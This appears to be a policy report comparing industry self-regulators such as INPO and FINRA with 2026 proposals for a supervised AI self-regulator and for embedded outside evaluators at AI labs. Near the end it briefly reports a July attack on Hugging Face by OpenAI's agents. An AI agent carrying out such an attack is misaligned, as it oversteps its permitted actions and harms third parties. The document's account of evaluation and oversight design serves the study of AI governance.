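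INPO keeps its grades and inspection reports from the public. Its officials feared that publication would make utilities less candid and lead managers to aim to satisfy the rules instead of trying to excel, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an investigation by Congress's auditors. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. NRC inspectors could also read the reports on site, but they weren't supposed to take copies or use them as grounds for regulatory action.

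This arrangement reduced what the public learned from the NRC as well. GAO found that about 12 times in two years, NRC staff decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of those warnings concerned relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. The NRC was publishing about 90 notices a year, so the loss was modest, but readers could not tell what was missing.

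Because the public never sees INPO's grades, INPO may make plants safer without helping anyone outside the industry judge how safe they are. People who live near a reactor have to rely on the NRC's published findings, and an AI body modeled on INPO would similarly need someone else to inform customers and voters.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants run far better than they used to. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, found that the median plant could produce 62.7% of its maximum output in 1980 and 91.1% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns at the median plant fell from 7.3 to none over the same period. Using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk models, the report also estimates that better equipment and fewer mishaps cut the risk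 at a range of plants by a factor of three to seven.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, the way King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. The trade association itself also credits the NRC and a new approach to regulation that focuses on the biggest risks. Ownership changed too. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate deregulation and mergers with a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. But these changes began in the late 1990s, so they can't explain the earlier gains.

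*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as showing that INPO reduced unexpected shutdowns. That research appears to be *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), a master's thesis that simulated how lessons spread from INPO to a utility. A simulation can show how INPO might improve a plant, but it doesn't measure INPO's actual effect.

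INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant for years.

I would still be surprised if peer inspections had made no difference.

 Inspectors carried good ideas from plant to plant, and most of the utilities weren't competing for the same customers.

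A voluntary body also has to attract newcomers. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

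### NASD and FINRA: strong powers and missed frauds

Stockbrokers have a self-regulator with much stronger formal powers. A 1938 law allowed them to organise one under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the SEC's chairman at the time, William O. Douglas, saw the government's role in supervising stock exchanges as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. NASD could fine or expel its members, and from 1983 Congress generally required brokers to belong to a self-regulator, so expulsion could put a firm out of business.

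NASD also owned Nasdaq, the stock market where many of its members traded. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, although they were allowed to. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth. Within days of the first newspaper reports, dealers began to use odd eighths for several large stocks, including Microsoft and Intel.

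The Justice Department concluded that dealers had followed an unwritten convention and made harassing phone calls to those who broke it. In 1996, 24 firms settled the case and agreed to let monitors record some of their traders' calls. The SEC censured NASD for failing to enforce its rules and for giving dealers too much influence over its work. Dealers later paid investors about $1 billion.

NASD put its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary, gave outsiders more say on its board and eventually sold Nasdaq. The SEC also changed the trading rules. The economist Michael Barclay and colleagues estimated that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank by about 30% afterwards. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

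Dozens of rivals had maintained the convention under their own regulator, and two professors exposed it because they could get the price data. Outsiders have no comparable record of AI labs' internal test results.

NASD and FINRA still missed two large frauds after the reforms. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a fraud that collapsed in December 2008, when his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that mostly didn't exist. NASD and FINRA had examined his brokerage repeatedly. FINRA pointed out that the fraud was in Madoff's investment-advice business, which it didn't oversee, but its own review found that examiners had missed signs worth pursuing. The review also found that NASD had received warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, had also received detailed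 warnings about Madoff and failed to act on them.

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which lets outsiders measure some of its results. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to show that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

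Critics also object that FINRA has too much power for a private organisation. Freedom-of-information law doesn't cover it, and courts usually protect it from lawsuits over its regulatory decisions. The Cato Institute describes how Congress strengthened the SEC's control over self-regulators in 1975, and how these bodies have gradually come to resemble parts of the government. *Markets as Regulators* (Gadinis and Jackson, 2007) likewise found that American securities self-regulators have broad powers but work under well-funded agencies with a strong tradition of enforcement.

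The broker Alpine Securities took this dispute to court when FINRA tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. In 2024 an appeals court held, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). A private AI body that could keep a lab's model off the market would probably need similar government review, which would slow its decisions somewhat.

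### Whether AI labs meet the conditions

| | NERC | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies that own, run or use the grid | All US nuclear utilities (26 in 2011) | Chemical companies (about 160 in 1996) | More than 3,200 brokerage firms |
| Who pays | Electricity users | Utilities, per reactor | Member companies | Member firms |
| Sanctions | Fines | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, reports to the regulator | Expulsion, in theory | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
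| Public authority behind it | FERC | NRC | No supervising agency | SEC |
| Evidence | No repeat of 2003, but deadly failures in Texas | Large gains with several possible causes | Fewer accidents, no faster cuts in pollution | Many cases brought, major frauds missed |

King and Lenox draw on the work of Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, to explain why INPO seems to have done better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, they competed less, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a utility if its peers failed to persuade it. Nuclear utilities also believed that an accident at one would hurt them all.

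A catastrophe at one AI lab could bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller failure may help its competitors, because a hospital that stops trusting one lab's model can buy another's. Nuclear utilities with local monopolies had little to gain from a neighbour's troubles. Fear of a shared disaster may also not be enough to make an industry regulate itself strictly. Offshore drillers faced a similar danger, yet the oil spill commission was still urging them to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon explosion had killed 11 people. INPO and Responsible Care were both created after disasters, so it would be unusual for labs to build a strict self-regulator before one.

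A self-regulator for frontier AI labs would easily meet the condition of having few members. But a body with only a handful of members is easier to capture, as the Washington Examiner notes. Peer inspection would also be awkward, because the visiting engineers would work for direct competitors and might see valuable secrets. Lending engineers for long periods would help if they couldn't return to their own labs until those secrets were out of date. A body made up of today's leading labs could also miss a newcomer that saw no reason to join, just as many reactor start-ups have seen no reason to join their industry's body.

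The AI labs' existing industry body is also a trade association, which makes it a poor base for a self-regulator. The oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute's role as the oil industry's chief lobbyist had compromised the safety standards it wrote. An industry representative said the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Nuclear utilities use separate bodies for the two jobs, INPO to inspect plants and the Nuclear Energy Institute to lobby.

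On sanctions, labs fall well short. A fine F deters a company only if

p × F ≥ g,

where p is the chance of getting caught and g is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a lab would gain $200 million by skipping some tests and launching a month early, and has a 25% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be at least $800 million. A fine of $1 million a day, the most that the 2005 law allowed NERC for one violation, would come to $30 million over the month. Blocking the launch would work better, but antitrust law makes that risky for a group of competitors. Insurance gives INPO some of its force because the NRC requires reactor owners to carry it, whereas a lab can launch a model without any.

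Labs also lack a regulator like the NRC, which can close a nuclear plant. The Commerce Department's testing centre examines models but doesn't license them. The government can pressure labs in other ways, but no law ties that pressure to a shared body's findings. Plans for an AI version of FINRA are meant to fill this gap.

Creating a supervising agency wouldn't be enough if the agency later came to rely on the industry. In 1981 the NRC sent teams to examine the management of ten nuclear plants. GAO found that the NRC then cut this to three to six plants a year because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026, according to Camacho, the NRC's chair was defending plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's safety culture. The EPA stepped back from regulating coal ash after electricity companies offered a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion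 gallons of the ash. An agency that supervises an AI self-regulator would need to keep testing some models itself, even when the self-regulator seemed to be doing well.

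## Proposals for a supervised self-regulator for frontier AI

In the summer of 2026, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, became the favourite American model for governing frontier AI. Labs liked it because industry helps write the rules, and some of their critics could accept it because a government agency has to approve those rules. The proposals differ widely in how easily that agency could overrule the labs, and by early December none had produced an organisation.

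### From a law student's article to the White House

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published on 29 April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, argued that labs cut back on safety because a company that spends longer on testing launches later and loses customers. He proposed requiring every lab to join one self-regulatory organization (SRO), so that the same delay would apply to all of them.

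Google adopted the structure in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) and links to Thomas's article. On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a personal version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Claims Journal's version of the report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump hadn't yet seen it.

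Hassabis's version won support from people who rarely agree. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. The timing helped, because in June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic disable its two best models, with no established procedure for restoring them, and the labs wanted something more predictable.

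Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). On 3 September, the Washington Examiner still described the administration as considering a FINRA-style body. On 29 September, the White House instead announced its voluntary accord with six companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

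*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the task force that followed. Neither the Treasury nor the SEC leads it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the task force gave the six companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, and that it set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The arrangement creates no shared body. The administration doesn't seem to have publicly adopted or dropped the Bessent plan.

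### Four versions of one idea

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published on 30 July, gives a much more detailed design. The table compares it with the other three proposals. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US developers above a computing threshold | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Any organisation whose model reaches set benchmark scores | Not reported |
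| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| Supervisor | An agency built from the Commerce Department's testing centre | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but unnamed | SEC |
| Board | Independent majority; labs elect the rest | Independent directors and industry | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Not reported |
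| Powers | Writes rules, tests models, audits labs, imposes lighter penalties | Sets standards, oversees auditors, receives their reports | Tests models, may coordinate a slowdown | Vets models; tests unspecified |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory by law, perhaps after a voluntary start | Voluntary audits first, possibly compulsory tests later | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, then mandatory | Not reported |
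| Foreign and open-weight models | Must meet US rules, but their developers get no vote | Covers foreign models; seeks mutual recognition abroad | Covers both | Not reported |

Most of the Bessent plan is unspecified, but its reported proposal to let Wall Street firms as well as AI companies help set safety standards is promising. Banks lose money when a model that is good at hacking passes a weak test, so they are in much the same position as the fire insurers who paid for Underwriters Laboratories. Banks would have less reason to worry about biological weapons.

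Hassabis would make testing compulsory once the body's methods had proved "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide this. If labs have a say, they can delay compulsory testing for years by continuing to find faults in the tests. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory rules. The simplest roadmap would be a law that sets the date when testing becomes compulsory.

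### Who has to join

Thomas would start with any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to measure, but it reflects the size of the training run rather than what the model can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years, and its developer would be exempt.

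Google also accepts 10^26 as a placeholder, to be followed quickly by a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The proposals differ on who should write that test. Google would leave it to the government's standards institute or to the FARO, and Hassabis would leave it to the new body. Thomas would have the supervising agency write it, with the SRO as an adviser, because existing members would gain by drawing the boundary to suit themselves. Thomas would also let the agency designate a company that had plainly arranged its affairs to escape the rules. This division of labour seems right, given how the Associated Press's members used their control over admission.

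### The board, and how industry could wear it down

On the board Thomas proposes, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Independent governors would have no material business tie to a member company, and the labs would jointly elect the industry governors. In April Thomas had suggested giving every lab a seat, which would have made the board unwieldy and let each company speak for its own interests.

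A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would then need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto anyone they approved. For the first board, the law would have to name the independent governors or create a special selection committee.

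This procedure should produce governors whom both sides respect, but it also lets industry eliminate the independent majority. Suppose a board has seven independent governors and five from industry, and any three industry governors can reject a candidate. If three independent governors finish their terms and industry rejects every replacement, the labs have a majority of five to four. The independent governors have no such veto over the people the labs elect. The charter could protect the independent majority by keeping governors in office until their successors take over, or by letting the supervisor fill any seat that has been empty for 90 days.

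Nguyen and colleagues describe a slower problem, "composition drift", in which a board's public members acquire new conflicts of interest. A board may also lose its independent majority through a rule change. FINRA's board had 12 public and 10 industry governors when Thomas wrote. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November to let industry hold the majority. The change would undo a safeguard that followed the 1996 case against FINRA's predecessor. An AI law should therefore require the independent majority directly, rather than leave it to rules that an agency can allow the regulator to change.

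### Rules, and the threat behind them

The SRO's technical staff would draft the rules, with help from engineers on loan from the labs. The board and then the supervisor would have to approve the rules before they took effect.

Thomas expects that the SRO, left alone, would write one set of rules that met the legal minimum and then stop. The grid's supervisor can order a new standard but not write one, while the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would combine these powers, so that the AI supervisor could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO did not respond adequately. A similar power might have given Texas binding cold-weather standards well before 2023.

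The labs have to believe that the supervisor will write a rule itself if they stall. Suppose they rate the burden of a rule from 0 to 10 and expect the supervisor's rule to be an 8. If they think the supervisor is 90% likely to act, stalling has an expected burden of 7.2, so they would rather write a 6 themselves. At 20%, the expected burden is only 1.6, and they have little reason to offer anything stricter. The 20% figure may be closer for now, since the vice-president spoke in September of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

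### Examination and appeal

Enforcement staff, working separately from the people who design the tests, would examine everything from a lab's choice of training data to its monitoring after release. A model would have to pass a set of safety tests before deployment. This would include models used only by the lab's own employees, which Hassabis's review before public release would not cover.

If examiners found a possible violation and the lab disagreed, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy, with a formal hearing as the last resort. The lab could appeal the result to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. The SRO could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would usually handle large fines and the suspension of models already on the market. The agency could also penalise the SRO for failing to enforce its rules.

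Appeals take time, and a frontier model may be out of date within months. A lab that thinks it failed a test unfairly will usually do better to add a safeguard and try again than to go through half a year of appeals. The examiners' first decision will therefore often go unchallenged, so their independence probably matters more than the details of the appeals process.

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year. An industry body could afford that, but it is hard to imagine on a government pay scale, and this is the main practical argument for an SRO. Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay such salaries, collect fees from industry and skip the usual rulemaking timetable, but Thomas says it has never given a direct regulator all of those freedoms.

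Each lab would also have safety officers, who would form a committee across companies and could warn the SRO's board directly. The SRO could require them to hold a licence to sign off on tests. An officer who resigned over a bad launch would keep the licence and could use it at another employer, which might make it easier for officers to refuse to sign off.

### Models from outside the club

Foreign developers would have to meet the SRO's rules without voting on them. Thomas considers full membership untenable for them, partly because foreign citizens can't get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model in the United States only after the SRO had certified it. This would cover most business use but wouldn't stop a determined individual from using an uncertified model.

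Open-weight models need a different approach, because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. The supervising agency would keep a list of open-weight models it had tested at public expense. Companies could deploy only the open-weight models on that list, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they hadn't weakened a model's safeguards or made it more dangerous. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately could ignore these rules. Kahn adds that a foreign government could build a dangerous model for its own use without needing access to the American market.

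### How much power the Constitution allows

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation may help the American government regulate, but it can't have the final say over other people's businesses. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them. In 2025 it used similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* to uphold a telephone subsidy fund, because the private company that runs the fund answers to a federal agency.

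In 2024, an appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel Alpine Securities before an SEC review, because the SEC could otherwise review the expulsion only after it had taken effect, by which time Alpine would probably have gone out of business. The ruling did not affect lesser penalties.

The litigation over a horse racing law tested provisions closer to those an AI law might contain. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power over doping and racetrack safety, supervised by the FTC. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking but objected to enforcement, because the authority could investigate and sue without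 the FTC's control. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider them in light of the telephone case.

By these standards, the power to keep a model off the market is the part of an AI body most open to challenge. Refusing one model is less drastic than expelling a company, but a small lab with a single important model might go out of business while waiting for a review. The supervisor could reduce the risk by reviewing every contested refusal within, say, ten days. Letting only the SRO enforce the rules would also be risky, which is one reason Thomas gives the supervisor parallel powers.

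Fast changes to tests are another weak point. Thomas proposed in April that minor changes, including new benchmarks, could take effect immediately unless the agency objected. Hassabis proposed updating the tests perhaps every quarter. If models must pass a new benchmark to launch, a court could treat it as a rule that needs approval before it takes effect. The agency might first approve a method for updating tests, so that each update only applied that method.

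Hassabis's plan would let the body set the benchmarks that define a frontier lab. This also looks vulnerable, because members could use the benchmarks to bring a competitor under their rules. Thomas wants to limit what the supervisor may edit, to guard against political interference, but tight limits could recreate the problem that made the first horse-racing law fail.

### The challenge to FINRA itself

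The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, makes the more basic objection that FINRA itself violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause (Morgan, 2026, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*). It argues that people who wield real executive power must be appointed by a method the clause allows, such as by the president with the Senate's consent, and that FINRA's examiners and rule-writers enforce federal law without any such appointment. The foundation has also made this argument in court, in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

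One reply is that the Appointments Clause applies to officers of the government, while FINRA is a private company whose decisions the SEC can overturn. FINRA has operated on that basis for years, though the appeals court in the Alpine case didn't settle the point. Congress could also avoid the objection by having the supervising agency appoint the self-regulator's board, as the SEC does for the board that oversees company auditors. The Supreme Court accepted that method in 2010.

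But that remedy would take away much of the SRO's independence under Thomas's design. In the same 2010 case, the Court struck down strong protections against removing members of the auditors' board. Thomas would let only the SRO's own board dismiss its members, because the president can now remove the heads of supervising agencies at will. If a court decided that the governors were government officers, it would probably strike down that protection against political interference.

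Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes the case for relying on private experts, as set out by Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas. The argument is that the government knows less about AI than the labs, writes rules slowly, and has institutions badly suited to large investments in the science of evaluation. Other countries may also accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government. Frazier nonetheless calls this argument "incomplete", because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers.

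Thomas answers that every form of regulation risks capture, and that an SRO can at least write its safeguards into its structure. That is a fair point, but it depends on Congress adopting those safeguards and not just creating a body called an SRO. Nguyen and colleagues also expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American body funded by industry, and propose reserving seats for allied governments.

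### Which agency should supervise

The SEC has more experience supervising self-regulatory organizations (SROs) than any other agency but, as Thomas points out, it lacks the technical staff and secure facilities to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. Kahn says it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise SROs. But other agencies supervise the SROs for the electric grid and horse racing, and Congress could also choose an agency other than the SEC for AI.

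Supporters of SEC supervision could reply that the SEC doesn't have to run the tests itself, since it could check that the board followed its procedures and get technical advice from elsewhere. This would work reasonably well for overseeing conflicts of interest and budgets, but the SEC would have to rely on someone else's judgment to spot a test that looks demanding and still misses the dangerous ability.

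Thomas would build the supervisor from the Commerce Department's testing centre, called CAISI when the design came out. The staff who evaluate models and coordinate with other agencies would leave the government's standards institute to form a regulator within the same department. Staff who develop standards, work with other countries or assess foreign models would stay at the institute. In April Thomas preferred a new agency, but now thinks that would be hard to get through Congress and could take years to set up.

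One drawback of the Commerce Department is that it traditionally promotes the industries it would be overseeing. Kahn also reports that the director of its centre resigned in July after about three months, and that people believed the centre had lost influence within the administration. Still, the centre has the right engineers, and a law could strengthen its position more easily than the SEC could hire such engineers. The centre therefore looks like the better supervisor for a body that tests models.

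### Rules against newcomers

An AI SRO might have a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA. Critics worry that such a small group would write rules to keep others out. Thomas replies that compliance would add little to the billions of dollars it already costs to train a frontier model, and that newcomers and their investors could object when the agency invited public comments.

The first reply deals only with money. A rule could also favour labs that use a particular safety technique, or require a long record of incident-free operation that no newcomer could have. Public comments help if the agency understands the technical point and is willing to overrule the industry's largest companies.

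Electing the industry governors could make things worse for newcomers. If the members vote separately for each of five seats, seven established labs can outvote five newcomers for every seat. Reserving a seat for recent entrants would at least provide one governor who would notice unfair treatment of newcomers. Thomas's broader answer is that labs want their rivals examined, because each rule burdens some labs more than others. That may encourage enforcement, but a newcomer's rivals also have the most to gain from enforcing a rule against it unfairly.

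A related worry is which dangers the rules will cover. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google would leave chatbots and other widely used products mainly to existing laws, and Thomas's SRO would deal only with catastrophic risks. A narrow remit makes the body easier to run, but Nguyen and colleagues want it to include privacy and other rights. Whatever remit Congress chooses, the body should state plainly which risks it examined when it passes a product, because many customers will take a pass to mean that the product is safe in general.

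### Findings that nobody may read

Google wants auditors to give companies a chance to fix the problems they find, then send their final reports to the FARO in confidence. Confidentiality makes sense because a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues add that a body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would be national-security secrets.

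The proposals include three levels of disclosure, fixed from the first day. Everyone would see a rating, the lab would see the confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities. Without fixed levels, officials tend to classify more and more information. A small group with clearance inside the intelligence agencies would tell the self-regulator about new threats but wouldn't write its tests.

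People still have to take a rating largely on trust if they can't see the evidence behind it. The body could support its ratings by publishing how often models fail their first test. In the earlier invented example, where 80% of models are safe, the strict body fails 22% of all models and the captured one about 7%. Over 20 models, that is four or five failures compared with one or two. Publishing the failure rate would not help attackers. The rate is only a rough guide, because careful labs might submit few models that fail. The body would also have to count failures before companies made repairs.

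### What Congress would have to pass

Thomas says a full SRO needs a law to make membership compulsory, give its rules legal force and allow labs to coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Congress had several other AI plans before it in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, by early June. In the same week, OpenAI proposed turning recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. Senator Dave McCormick has backed the FINRA model, according to Morgan.

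State laws may be the hardest part of the bargain. Thomas expects technology companies to accept binding federal rules if these replace the states' rules, and safety advocates to give up state laws if the federal ones have real force. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an October review of a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) similarly insisted that a federal law must override state ones. Safety advocates risk losing the state laws on the day the act passes, then waiting years for the SRO to write its first serious rule. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the supervisor had approved federal rules on the same subjects.

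Thomas also suggests starting without Congress. The president could sponsor a voluntary body with protection from antitrust suits under the Defense Production Act, which allows approved agreements between companies for national defence. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that follow the body's approved standards. Labs that joined early would help set norms that would probably last, which Thomas sees as a reason for them to join. Their early influence is also a reason to appoint the independent governors before the labs agree on the first test.

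## An independent nonprofit as evaluator

Nonprofits don't need legislation from Congress to evaluate AI labs. In the autumn of 2026, while a supervised self-regulator was still only a proposal, METR and other outside evaluators agreed to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI as embedded assessors, with standing access to some of the labs' internal systems. The evaluators can't force a lab to do anything, so the value of their findings depends heavily on what the labs let them see and publish.

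### What nonprofit status secures

One of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, Goodfire, is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The owners of such a company could still make a great deal of money by selling it to a lab it assesses, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with that lab.

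A nonprofit's directors don't face this temptation, because the non-distribution constraint stops them from profiting from a sale or a favourable verdict. But the constraint doesn't give an evaluator access to labs, money to pay its staff or independence from its donors.

It also doesn't stop a lab from hiring the evaluator's staff one at a time. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 at a nonprofit, could earn $1 million at a lab, and has a 20% chance of moving to one next year. That chance is worth $140,000 in expected pay. If a harsh report halved it, the researcher would lose $70,000 in expected pay, even if nobody at the lab applied any pressure. Many researchers at evaluators probably care more about the work than the money, since they could have joined a lab already, but someone reading their reports can't tell which ones do.

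### METR's money and its neighbours

METR's income comes mostly from donations, with a small part from a technical assistance contract. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) explains that METR would use the money to test whether models can act as autonomous agents, while RAND worked on misuse. METR now also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters.

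METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, posting online as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by a frontier AI company's employees or at their direction. The rule as worded doesn't cover former employees or investors who own shares in a lab. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Having many donors makes it easier to survive losing one, but doesn't help if most of them have similar views or investments.

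Labs also support METR in kind. The founder's post cited free access to models, sometimes for research not tied to a particular evaluation, as an example of a conflicting incentive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic but did use free tokens, the units in which labs meter model use.

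A sharper complaint concerns METR's social ties to AI labs. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same under similar rules.

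This objection is serious, although METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it. Few people understand these models, and many of them know one another. But METR could keep staff with close personal ties to a lab off that lab's assessments and publish how often it had to do so.

Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, and SecureBio, which works with Anthropic on evaluation, are also nonprofits, but not all evaluators are. Apollo Research markets a monitoring tool called Watcher alongside its assessments. Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a listed consulting company, and held early talks with Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture may meet that condition, but it also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Claude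 to businesses, so it profits when customers trust Anthropic's models.

### What the labs agreed to in late 2026

Outside evaluators used to test finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might also do harm inside the lab before its release. Some risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

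In September 2026 the chief executives of both labs promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

| | Anthropic and METR (October) | OpenAI and its assessors (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A set topic for each assessor, with selected models, data and documents |
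| People and time | Six METR staff, under a promise of ongoing access | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, within preset categories | OpenAI, for confidential or non-public information |
| Who may delay publication | Anthropic has no veto, but its redaction review comes first | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who settles disputes | Anthropic decides whether material falls in a category | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |
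| Who can end it | Anthropic, according to Gyges | The pilots have fixed lengths, and any extension needs OpenAI's consent |

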